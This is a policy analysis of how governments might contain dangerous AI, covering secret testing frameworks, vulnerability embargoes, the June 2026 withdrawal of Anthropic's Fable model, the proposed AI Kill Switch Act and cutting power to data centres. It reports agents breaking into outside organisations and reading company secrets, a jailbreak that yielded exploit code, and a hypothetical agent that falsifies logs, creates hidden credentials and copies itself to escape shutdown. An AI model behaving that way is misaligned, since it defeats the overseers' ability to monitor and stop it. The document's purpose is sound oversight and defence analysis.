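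On October 30 it refused to release any of the 30 records it had found on the framework itself. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that this came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the government's grounds:

- National security: disclosure could cause "grave damage".
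- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects threat information that companies share with the government.
- Commercial confidentiality: the list of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists.
- Legal privilege, including presidential communications, internal deliberations and lawyers' advice.

The commercial ground is the most convincing, since a company might not hand over its customer list if competitors could then obtain it. The national security ground is harder to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because that FOIA exemption applies only to properly classified information. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, described the benchmarks and thresholds as classified but the framework as unclassified. If that was right, somebody must have classified the framework later.

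Protect Democracy requested the text on August 7. After such a request, an official may classify a document only if the agency's head, deputy head or another designated senior official takes part in or directs the decision. The phrase "grave damage" also matches neither the standard for Secret information ("serious damage") nor the one for Top Secret ("exceptionally grave damage"), though this may just be loose drafting. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the government's grounds.

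A better reason for secrecy is that developers or foreign governments that knew the thresholds could build models to score just below them. But the thresholds are part of the classified benchmarking process, so the administration could keep them secret and still publish who conducts the review, how long it takes and what a developer must do.

Critics object to more than the missing text. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wrote on X that "secret, voluntary rules" are no way to regulate the world's most important technology. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026) argues that the executive branch, without any law from Congress, is choosing which companies can sell their products, and that it has retaliated against AI companies before. The nonprofit's court filing adds that state legislators are writing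 AI standards without being able to see the federal ones. Axios points out that US allies have the same problem.

Companies have a real interest in some confidentiality. The 2015 information-sharing law lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and came up for renewal again in September 2026. A senior official warned that GOLD EAGLE, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. This is a good reason to protect the information companies give the government, but a much weaker reason to keep secret what the government tells them.

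ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the government's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research. In August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials said that the centre's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

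The centre has a budget of only $10 million a year and no permanent leader, so a lack of staff may be part of the explanation. Whatever the reason, outside companies that want to know how a model behaves before giving it access to their systems have one fewer independent source.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Roughly 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language. In October 2026 its maintainers were preparing fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a server without a password. Researchers had suspected a flaw in 2024 but could not work out how to exploit it. *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026) reports that researchers using OpenAI's models later found a working method.

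The maintainers planned to release the fixes and the details together, but word leaked a day early, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. Website owners knew something was badly wrong but had no fix to install. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. The maintainers released the fixes on October 21.

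The attacks started before the leak, so the leak did not create the danger. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, four days before the fixes. Somebody had either learned of the flaws from inside the embargo or found them independently. At least one attacker therefore knew about the flaws during those four days, while the embargo kept the information from defenders.

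Mass exploitation attempts began shortly after the fixes came out. This is common, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. A fix always reveals part of the secret, so the embargo could only have provided time to prepare one.

The attempts did little damage at first. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that by October 22 the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of them, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed. Japanese banks had gone offline anyway. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* later reported successful attacks but no mass exploitation. The damage may have grown by November 4, when Ferreira (2026) wrote in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* of an exploit that "ravages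 servers".

The case supports a short embargo with a plan for ending it early. The maintainers needed time to write a fix that worked, and publishing the attack method on October 17 would have let far more people use it. But once anyone saw real attacks, a warning without technical details would have let large sites restrict access or watch their servers more closely. Such a warning can disrupt services, as it did in Japan, where banks went offline over an attack that officials had not yet seen succeed, though a bank could reasonably prefer a day offline to a break-in.

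Embargoes will probably have to become shorter. The PHP flaw was fairly safe for two years because nobody knew how to exploit it, and then AI supplied the missing step. Other people with similar models could work out how to exploit a flaw while its maintainer is still testing the fix.

### How much to keep secret about a rogue AI

A rogue AI incident differs from the PHP case because the agent already knows how it got in. Keeping the flaw secret would not slow that agent down, although it could stop people or other agents from exploiting the same flaw. The teams that fought the Morris worm made a sensible compromise by explaining how it worked but withholding their reconstructed code. OpenAI's responders could likewise tell JFrog about the flaw in its server software before telling the public about the agents that had used it.

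A more unusual worry is that a rogue system could read the response plans. An agent with internet access can look up published guidance, and developers may train later models on it. The ten federal practices from October are already public. Keeping plans inside a company would not fully protect them either, because OpenAI's agents read hundreds of the company's stored secrets on July 19.

A plan that fails if the opponent reads it is therefore a poor plan against this kind of opponent. It would be safer to publish who has authority to act and what they must do, and to keep only a few details secret, such as the passphrases that responders use to verify each other and the exact signals that trigger an alert. Responders could store these secrets on paper or on machines that no agent can reach.

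Officials may also fear panic, though disaster researchers have generally found that mass panic is rarer than officials expect. A vague warning can still lead to expensive precautions, but a specific one, such as the short flaw description that Services Australia needed in August, should do less harm.

Trade secrets are a more legitimate concern, since an agent's full logs can reveal how a developer trains and tests its models. Redaction can protect most of these secrets, but it also lets the company hide embarrassing details. An independent reader of the full version can at least tell the public whether anything important is missing, as METR's investigators did for OpenAI.

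Secrecy does harm that is easy to miss because it falls on the people left out. The Conficker volunteers lost trust in the US government when they kept sending it information and got little back. Secrecy can also keep others from learning from an incident. Forlini notes that after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic confirmed that its own models had hacked into other organisations three times. The order of events suggests, though it doesn't prove, that OpenAI's admission prompted others to check their records. OpenAI itself had found the Medicare intrusion when it reviewed old tests after the break-in.

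For most incidents, an embargo with a fixed end date seems better than classification. The need for secrecy usually ends when the affected companies have fixed the flaw, which may take days or weeks. Information stays classified for ten years if the official who classifies it can't set an earlier date, and a leak doesn't automatically declassify it.

### Warning people who have no security clearance

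Sometimes the government will learn about a rogue AI from a source it has to protect, such as an intercepted message or an ally's confidential report. The engineers who could stop the system may work for a cloud company and have no clearance. Normally a person must pass a background check, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know before seeing classified information.

The simplest solution is to remove the classified details from the warning. An engineer needs to know which address to block or which account to disable, but rarely how the government found out. The classification order tells officials to put classified material in a separate addendum where practicable, or to write a version they can share more widely. An agency could then send the unclassified warning under a TLP label.

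If the secret can't be separated from the warning, officials have other options:

- **Clearances in advance.** The Department of Homeland Security can sponsor clearances for some staff at companies that run critical infrastructure, and defence contractors often have cleared employees already. The checks can take months, so they are no use to someone who first hears of the problem during an incident.
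- **Emergency disclosure.** The order lets the head of an agency, or a person they designate, share classified information with uncleared people when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The information stays classified, and officials must disclose as little as possible.
- **A cleared intermediary.** The government has given classified signs of cyberattacks to approved internet companies, which used them to block attacks on customers who never saw the information.

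An employee with a security clearance may be unable to act alone. If one person at a data centre knows why a customer's machines must be switched off but cannot tell the manager or the technicians, those colleagues may reasonably refuse to do it. An emergency disclosure would have to include everyone needed to carry out the action, or come with an unclassified instruction that they can trust.

Agencies would also need an official on call who can approve the wording at any hour, including at weekends.

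## Ordering a company to withdraw a model

A government that considers a model too dangerous to leave in use can order the developer to withdraw it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that night, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1.

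Officials were worried that people would use Fable to attack software. Neither model had acted without instructions, so this was not a rogue AI incident, but the order is still a useful test of how fast a government can take a model out of use.

Anthropic had released Fable and Mythos, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable has strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence.

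### How an export rule reached a product sold at home

US export regulations cover "technology" as well as physical goods. The Commerce Department got from there to Anthropic's American customers in four steps:

1. A company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has, in law, exported it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".
2. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation.
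3. The letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could have access to Fable or Mythos. It applied even to Anthropic's own foreign staff.
4. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) says that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. BIS had often sent letters of this kind to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this directive unprecedented.

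The legal theory is weak because it is unclear whether somebody who uses a model over the internet has received an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS has classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered it.

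The regulations exempt the machine-readable form of a program from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. That exemption weakens one reply the department could make, which is that a foreign company can extract a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to Canadians and Britons.

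Rozenshtein thought the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard Law Review essay, written with access to the text, calls the letter's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

Even if the theory is sound, it would work poorly against a rogue AI because an export order controls who may receive a technology. If an agent went rogue on its developer's own computers in the United States, the order would not require the company to stop running it.

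### The evidence and Anthropic's answer

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

The concern came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The keepingpacenews article *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* reports that Amazon told senior officials on Thursday evening. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, so the government took about a day to decide.

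Rozenshtein gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only when Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, something defenders do every day.

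Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the one exploit. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tried could, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and more than 40 cybersecurity specialists made a similar point in an open letter. Anthropic's account shifted slightly between June 12, when it mentioned only minor flaws that were already known, and June 30, when it acknowledged the exploit code.

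The government has published much less. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have one dangerous gap, but on the public evidence this gap looks small.

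Kessler also confirmed that no other department had to approve the letter. BIS normally consults the State, Defense and Energy departments on licence applications, but "is informed" letters don't require their sign-off. This helps explain why the order went out so quickly and why there was no one to challenge the evidence beforehand.

### Hours to withdraw and weeks to restore

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
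| June 11, evening | Amazon tells senior officials about the jailbreak |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the letter |
| June 12, late evening | Anthropic disables both models for all users |
| June 26 | The Commerce Department lets certain trusted partners use Mythos again |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable returns to users worldwide |

Fortune (2026) had reported the shutdown by 12:25 a.m. on June 13, so Anthropic took about seven hours at most. That is fast for a Friday night, and much faster than the ten days OpenAI needed in July to find the last known running copy of its research model. But Anthropic had an easier task, because it only had to close its customers' access, which passed through systems that it and its cloud partners controlled. It did not have to find every copy in its own laboratories, and it presumably kept running the model,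 since it spent the next two weeks testing and improving Fable's safeguards.

Anthropic also disagreed with the order but obeyed it. We can therefore learn little from the case about companies that stall or have lost control of their own systems.

Users had no warning. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes Al Carns, a British politician, complaining that a foreign government switched the model off while British companies were testing it and hospitals were piloting it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss stunted the cyber capabilities of US allies. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration,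 said the order undercut the government's programme to sell American AI abroad.

Fable had been on sale for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, and the company's older models stayed available. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do far more damage.

Anthropic got the controls lifted by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. In a June 26 letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick cited "significant progress" in daily talks.

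No court ruled on the order, so the government could use the same legal theory again. Legion LegalTech, which was building Fable into its software for lawyers, sued on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the suit once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

That possibility affects companies even when they receive no letter. Kessler told the House committee that developers who stay outside the voluntary White House framework should by now understand that BIS can restrict their models. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. He writes that because the framework is still secret, it is unclear which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

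Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the withdrawal order the worst version of a licensing regime, because it came after release and followed no agreed threshold for danger. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also asks Congress to legislate, so that the rules bind the next administration too.

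### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced such a law on July 23. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that meet three conditions:

- They operate an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing, at US cloud prices.
- They offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar.
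- They and their affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

If "it" in the revenue condition means one particular model, no model would qualify in the year of its release, and the bill would not have covered Fable 5 in June. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could fix this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days and every year after that.

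A covered company would have to maintain the ability to stop running the model, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to DHS within 15 days of learning about it. An incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing and involves one of the following:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
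- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

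The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order through the director of CISA, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, so DHS might suspend a few accounts before it ended all access. When writing the rules, DHS would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version.

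| | Export order of June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials |
| Ground for the order | None stated in the letter | A covered incident "has occurred" |
| What the company must do | Deny access to foreign nationals without a licence | Anything from suspending accounts to shutting the model down |
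| How to challenge it | Apply for a licence, negotiate or sue | Petition DHS within 48 hours; go to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| Penalty for disobeying | Civil and criminal | Civil, up to $20 million a day |
| Who learns of it | Only the company, at first | Users, as far as practicable, and Congress |

A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and records, warn its users and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check the confirmation by audit or inspection. This check is one of the bill's best features. In July OpenAI announced that it had deactivated its research model, and a day later it found another checkpoint from the same family running.

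The right to petition gives a company limited protection. A petition does not suspend the order, DHS decides petitions against its own orders, and a petition fails if DHS does not respond within five days. Still, the company would know the outcome within a week, whereas Anthropic negotiated for 18 days.

The fines might not deter the largest developers. A company with more than $7.3 billion in annual revenue takes in more than $20 million a day, so it could in principle earn more by keeping a model running than it would pay in fines. DHS could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which may be the stronger deterrent.

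### The bill after the elections, and California's plan

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November elections and the start of the new Congress in January. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lieu will be well placed to do that because House Democrats, who will hold the majority, elected him chair of their caucus on November 18, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

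On the same day, Governor Gavin Newsom of California published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would also set minimum safety standards for all AI developers and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. The AI Kill Switch Act has few such measures for preventing an emergency.

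The recommendations are not law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. A state bill would have to settle what counts as an emergency, who signs the order and how a company can appeal. The federal bill at least addresses all three.

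A California order could affect users far outside the state. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there, and the June order showed that a company might switch off a model for everyone when it can't separate the users covered by an order from the rest. Having two authorities could help if one is slow to act. It could also leave a company with conflicting instructions during an incident, for example if California ordered a model switched off while federal agencies were using it to defend their networks.

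Congress may limit what states can do. The original version of another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since published a summary of the bill under which stricter state laws would stand. The original list does not include emergency shutdowns, so California might keep the power to order them either way. Lieu says he would reject a federal law that stops states from going further.

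### How well a shutdown power would work

The triggers are worded broadly in some places and narrowly in others. "A goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator" could describe a coding agent that tidies up files nobody asked it to touch. There is no agreed test for whether a model has concealed an "intention". A company could reasonably complain that it can't tell in advance what would bring an order. The bill's supporters can answer that Congress can't list every way a model might misbehave, and that the order must be proportionate to the incident. That requirement would make it hard for DHS to justify shutting down a popular model for tidying files.

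The narrowness of this power seems a bigger problem. DHS could give an order only after an incident "has occurred". If officials had good evidence that a model was about to escape, they would have to wait unless it had already hidden something from its monitors, which would itself count as an incident.

Lieu's office said the bill addresses the problems behind both the June order and the Hugging Face break-in (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill probably would not have covered either case. In June, a person had tricked a model, and nobody had reported harm. Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model. DHS could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents got into another company's servers, but it would be making that argument during an emergency. Congress could fix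 this by covering any model, released or not, that affects computers outside its developer's control.

Political abuse is a serious concern because the June order already looked suspicious to many people. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and the company was fighting the label in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with similar abilities from other companies. None of this proves that officials acted out of spite, and the worry about Fable came from one of Anthropic's own investors. But because the government gave its order in a secret letter without reasons, it had no good way to show that it had acted fairly.

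The bill would improve on this, since DHS would have to identify an incident, explain its decision to Congress and defend it in court. But these safeguards mostly apply after the model is off, and the officials whom the Secretary must consult also serve the president. The bill would also leave the export rules in place, so an administration that found the bill's conditions inconvenient could send another letter under them. To prevent that, Congress would have to say that the new power replaces the old one for models already in use.

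Lieu and Moran's supporters reply that the lack of any clear power is worse. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to have that ability. The poll is good evidence that the idea is popular, but it doesn't show whether this bill's triggers and appeals are the right ones.

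A company could also have a switch without knowing whether it works. The bill requires companies to maintain one but does not explicitly require them to practise using it, and CISA's audit comes only after an order. DHS should add drills when it writes the rules, because the June withdrawal tested only the easiest kind of shutdown. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a switch would itself bring disaster. That seems overstated, but a switch that can turn off a model everywhere would be an attractive target for attackers, and an abrupt shutdown could disable services that depend on the model. The bill's provision for moving users to a backup would help with such disruption if companies prepared the backups beforehand.

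Ordering a developer to withdraw a model cannot remove copies that the developer does not control. Khawam (2026) makes this point about published weights in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. It also applies to stolen weights and to an agent that has copied itself elsewhere. A company that only publishes weights and sells no hosted service might not be a covered company under the bill.

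The bill might still help just before a model copies itself to other machines. A model that gets access to its own weights without permission would already meet the definition of an incident, and an order at that moment could prevent the copying. The order would have to come very quickly, and the 15 days companies have to report an incident would be far too long. Once copies were running on other people's machines, officials would have to turn to whoever owns those machines or supplies their network connection and electricity.

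## Cutting electricity to a data centre

No computer runs without power, so cutting a data centre's electricity could stop an AI system that nobody can switch off. In October 2026 Colgan and colleagues, writing for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut the power fast enough, and that cutting a site off from the grid is "at best a weak backstop".

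A shutdown order could fail in several ways. For example, the building where the agent is running may be hard to find, backup power there could keep the agent running, and it may be unclear which institution can act and under what law.

The study covers only US authority over places where models are in active use. It assumes that officials can identify the hardware and that the system is dangerous enough to justify cutting the power, but not so dangerous that everyone would ignore the law. Colgan and colleagues reason that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were under threat.

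### A cyber agent on rented machines

The study's main example is the imagined mid-sized firm, described earlier, that runs an agent built on licensed weights in a shared data centre. The firm has trained the agent for commercial cyber operations, and over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It starts extracting payments that it presents as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders can respond. The earlier steps of the response ladder fail as follows:

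1. **Monitoring.** The agent's falsified logs show nothing wrong.
2. **Revoking credentials.** The agent has created extra credentials under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list of them.
3. **Shutting down the model.** The developer's licence limits what the firm may build and sell but doesn't let the developer switch anything off.
4. **Shutting down the facility.** The data centre's operator might refuse to act without a court order.
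5. **Disconnecting the network.** Officials might leave one of the agent's connections open.

The failure of the fourth step is the least convincing. Many data centres have an emergency switch that cuts a room's batteries and generators as well as its grid supply, so one cooperative manager could end the incident in seconds. The manager might still hesitate, because the customer would insist that its logs look normal, and a data centre that wrongly cut off a customer could expect a lawsuit. Legal protection for operators who act in good faith on an official warning might therefore achieve more than new authority over the grid.

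Investigators also have to find the right building. An agent that has broken into hundreds of organisations can route its traffic through their computers, so a trace may lead to one of those organisations instead. Even if investigators have the correct address, the local utility would be little help in narrowing the search, because it may measure the electricity going into the whole building without knowing which tenant is running which model.

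### Legal routes and how long they might take

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026), a report on the study, describes the problem as mainly legal. Grid rules were not written for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or a computing facility that harms people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the agent could use the delay to copy itself.

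The table sets out the likeliest routes. The times are rough estimates, because nobody has tried any of these powers on a rogue AI.

| Route | Usual purpose | Possible time to an order | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility disconnects the customer under its terms of service | Unpaid bills, dangerous equipment | Hours if the utility sees a danger; days or weeks if it must give notice | The harm is happening somewhere else |
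| Temporary court order | Preventing immediate, irreparable harm | Hours to several days | The judge needs evidence, a legal claim and the right defendant |
| Energy Department emergency order | Power shortages | Hours to days | The power concerns supplying electricity, and data centres have backup |
| Grid security emergency order | Attacks on the grid | Hours to days, once the president has declared an emergency in writing | The order has to protect the grid |

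A utility's terms of service normally let it disconnect a customer immediately if the customer's equipment endangers people or the network, but the imagined agent's equipment would be working properly. Many local building codes also let an official order a building's utilities disconnected to remove an immediate hazard to life or property. A city might try to use this power, but the codes are about hazards such as bad wiring and gas leaks, and a utility could reasonably ask a judge to confirm the order first.

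Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route if private firms won't act. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, and the order can last 14 days before any extension. The government would still need to explain which law the firm had broken, even though nobody had told the agent to break in anywhere. It might also have trouble binding the utility, which has done nothing wrong. An order addressed to the data centre would avoid that problem and be more useful, because it could also cover the generators.

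Several days would be a long time in an incident like this, since the attack on Hugging Face lasted less than three days. The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic took about a day, even though it didn't need a judge.

The Energy Secretary can act faster than a court because section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act allows emergency electricity orders without notice or a hearing. These orders can require temporary connections and the generation, delivery and transmission of electricity, but the section has no explicit provision for cutting off a particular customer because of what its computers are doing.

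Two recent US government measures assumed that data centres would keep running without grid power. Hale (2026) reported in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that the department told East Coast data centres in July to run on their own generators, leaving more grid power for air conditioning. Combs (2026) reported in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that another emergency measure, in October, allowed a power distributor to direct large customers to backup supplies.

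A 2015 amendment to the same Act might fit the study's example better, because the imagined agent has broken into utilities. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the Energy Secretary can order measures to protect critical electrical equipment for up to 15 days at a time. The definition of such an emergency includes a "malicious act using electronic communication". Lawyers could argue about whether an AI system that nobody instructed can act maliciously. If the agent had attacked only hospitals, this power would probably not apply.

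### Data centres that left the grid and kept running

Even an instant legal order to cut the electricity could fail to shut down a data centre, because backup power could keep it running. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running after losing their grid connection. Northern Virginia, the world's busiest data centre market, has had three such events since July 2024.

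| Date | What failed | Demand that left the grid |
|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2024 | A surge protector on a 230-kilovolt line | About 1,500 megawatts (MW) |
| February 17, 2025 | A high-voltage line | About 1,800 MW |
| July 22, 2026 | A 230-kilovolt line, after a mechanical failure | About 3,800 MW |

In 2024 a fault caused a series of disturbances, each lasting milliseconds. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that 60 data centres automatically switched to batteries as a precaution. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) puts the number at about 70 and says that roughly 40 switched over in February 2025.

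The 2026 event was the largest that PJM, the region's grid operator, has experienced. It began at 7:56 a.m., according to Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation by one of PJM's engineering managers. PJM describes two waves. After 2,970 MW of demand disappeared, the voltage on the network rose, and this drove off another 1,099 MW. (The two waves add up to slightly more than Wharton's total.)

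These events are good evidence that backup systems take over automatically at dozens of sites at once. They are weaker evidence about a deliberate cut, because no utility had disconnected the data centres. NERC's *Incident Review Large Load Loss*, by the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the 2024 loss as "customer-initiated". Grid Status' *Byte Blackouts* notes that data centres in Virginia dropped off the grid and stayed off for their own reasons. The data centres could have returned to grid power long before their fuel ran low, so the events don't show how long they could have run on backup power.

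### How long the fuel might last

Batteries usually carry a data centre for the few minutes it takes to start its generators. After that, the running time depends on the stored fuel and the load. A large diesel generator produces very roughly 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity from a litre of fuel, so:

hours of running time = litres of fuel × 4 ÷ load in kilowatts

The Virginia figures give a realistic load, averaging 25 MW per data centre in 2024 (1,500 MW across 60 data centres) and 45 MW in 2025 (1,800 MW across 40). If a site stored an assumed 300,000 litres of diesel, it could generate 1,200 megawatt-hours of electricity.

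| Load | Running time on 300,000 litres |
|---|---|
| 45 MW (average site in February 2025) | About 27 hours |
| 25 MW (average site in July 2024) | 48 hours |
| 5 MW (a 25 MW site after most tenants have left) | 240 hours, or 10 days |

Cutting the grid supply would probably lead other tenants to move their work to another site. The fuel they no longer needed could then keep the agent running for longer, as the last row shows. Fuel deliveries would extend the time further.

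Officials could turn back trucks carrying fuel for the backup generators, but a government that can control access to the site can probably also send someone inside to stop the generators or unplug the agent's machines. Cutting the grid supply would then add very little. It would be most useful where officials can't get into the building, but even there the generators would keep running for a day or more before their fuel ran out.

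Some future data centres will have no grid supply to cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered site that Amazon is developing in West Texas and a site of about 2 gigawatts that Microsoft is developing nearby with Chevron. Officials would have to cut off the gas or shut down the generators, using different legal powers. This might work faster than cutting a normal site off the grid, since gas is harder to store in bulk than diesel, but that depends on what backup the sites have.

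### What a sudden cut could do to the grid

An abrupt disconnection can also endanger other customers, because generators keep producing power that nobody is using. NERC compared a loss on the scale of the Virginia events to a large nuclear plant coming online without warning, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

The danger to the grid depends heavily on how much power the data centre uses. A grid that survived the loss of 3,800 MW should barely be affected by disconnecting one 25 MW building. For a campus that uses more than a gigawatt, the utility would have to warn the grid operator so that power plants could reduce their output before the cut. Officials should therefore include the grid operator in the decision, even if this delays them by some minutes.

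Current reforms are meant to keep data centres connected to the grid. After the July event, PJM considered "ride-through" standards (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*), which would require a data centre's equipment to tolerate brief disturbances without disconnecting. NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to federal regulators in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Better ride-through would protect the grid from accidents like those in Virginia, but it would not stop a data centre from starting its generators after a deliberate cut.

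### An agent that moves before the order arrives

The study's main caveat is that it leaves out agents that can re-establish themselves elsewhere before an order arrives. Colgan and colleagues say some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device.

*Can we just pull the plug?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that a smarter-than-human AI would hide its plans until it had escaped. By the time its operators noticed, it might be running in a hostile country's data centre, or as smaller copies on stolen computers. The Brown study's argument does not require a claim this strong. A less capable agent might not plan so far ahead, and it would still have to find chips powerful enough to run on.

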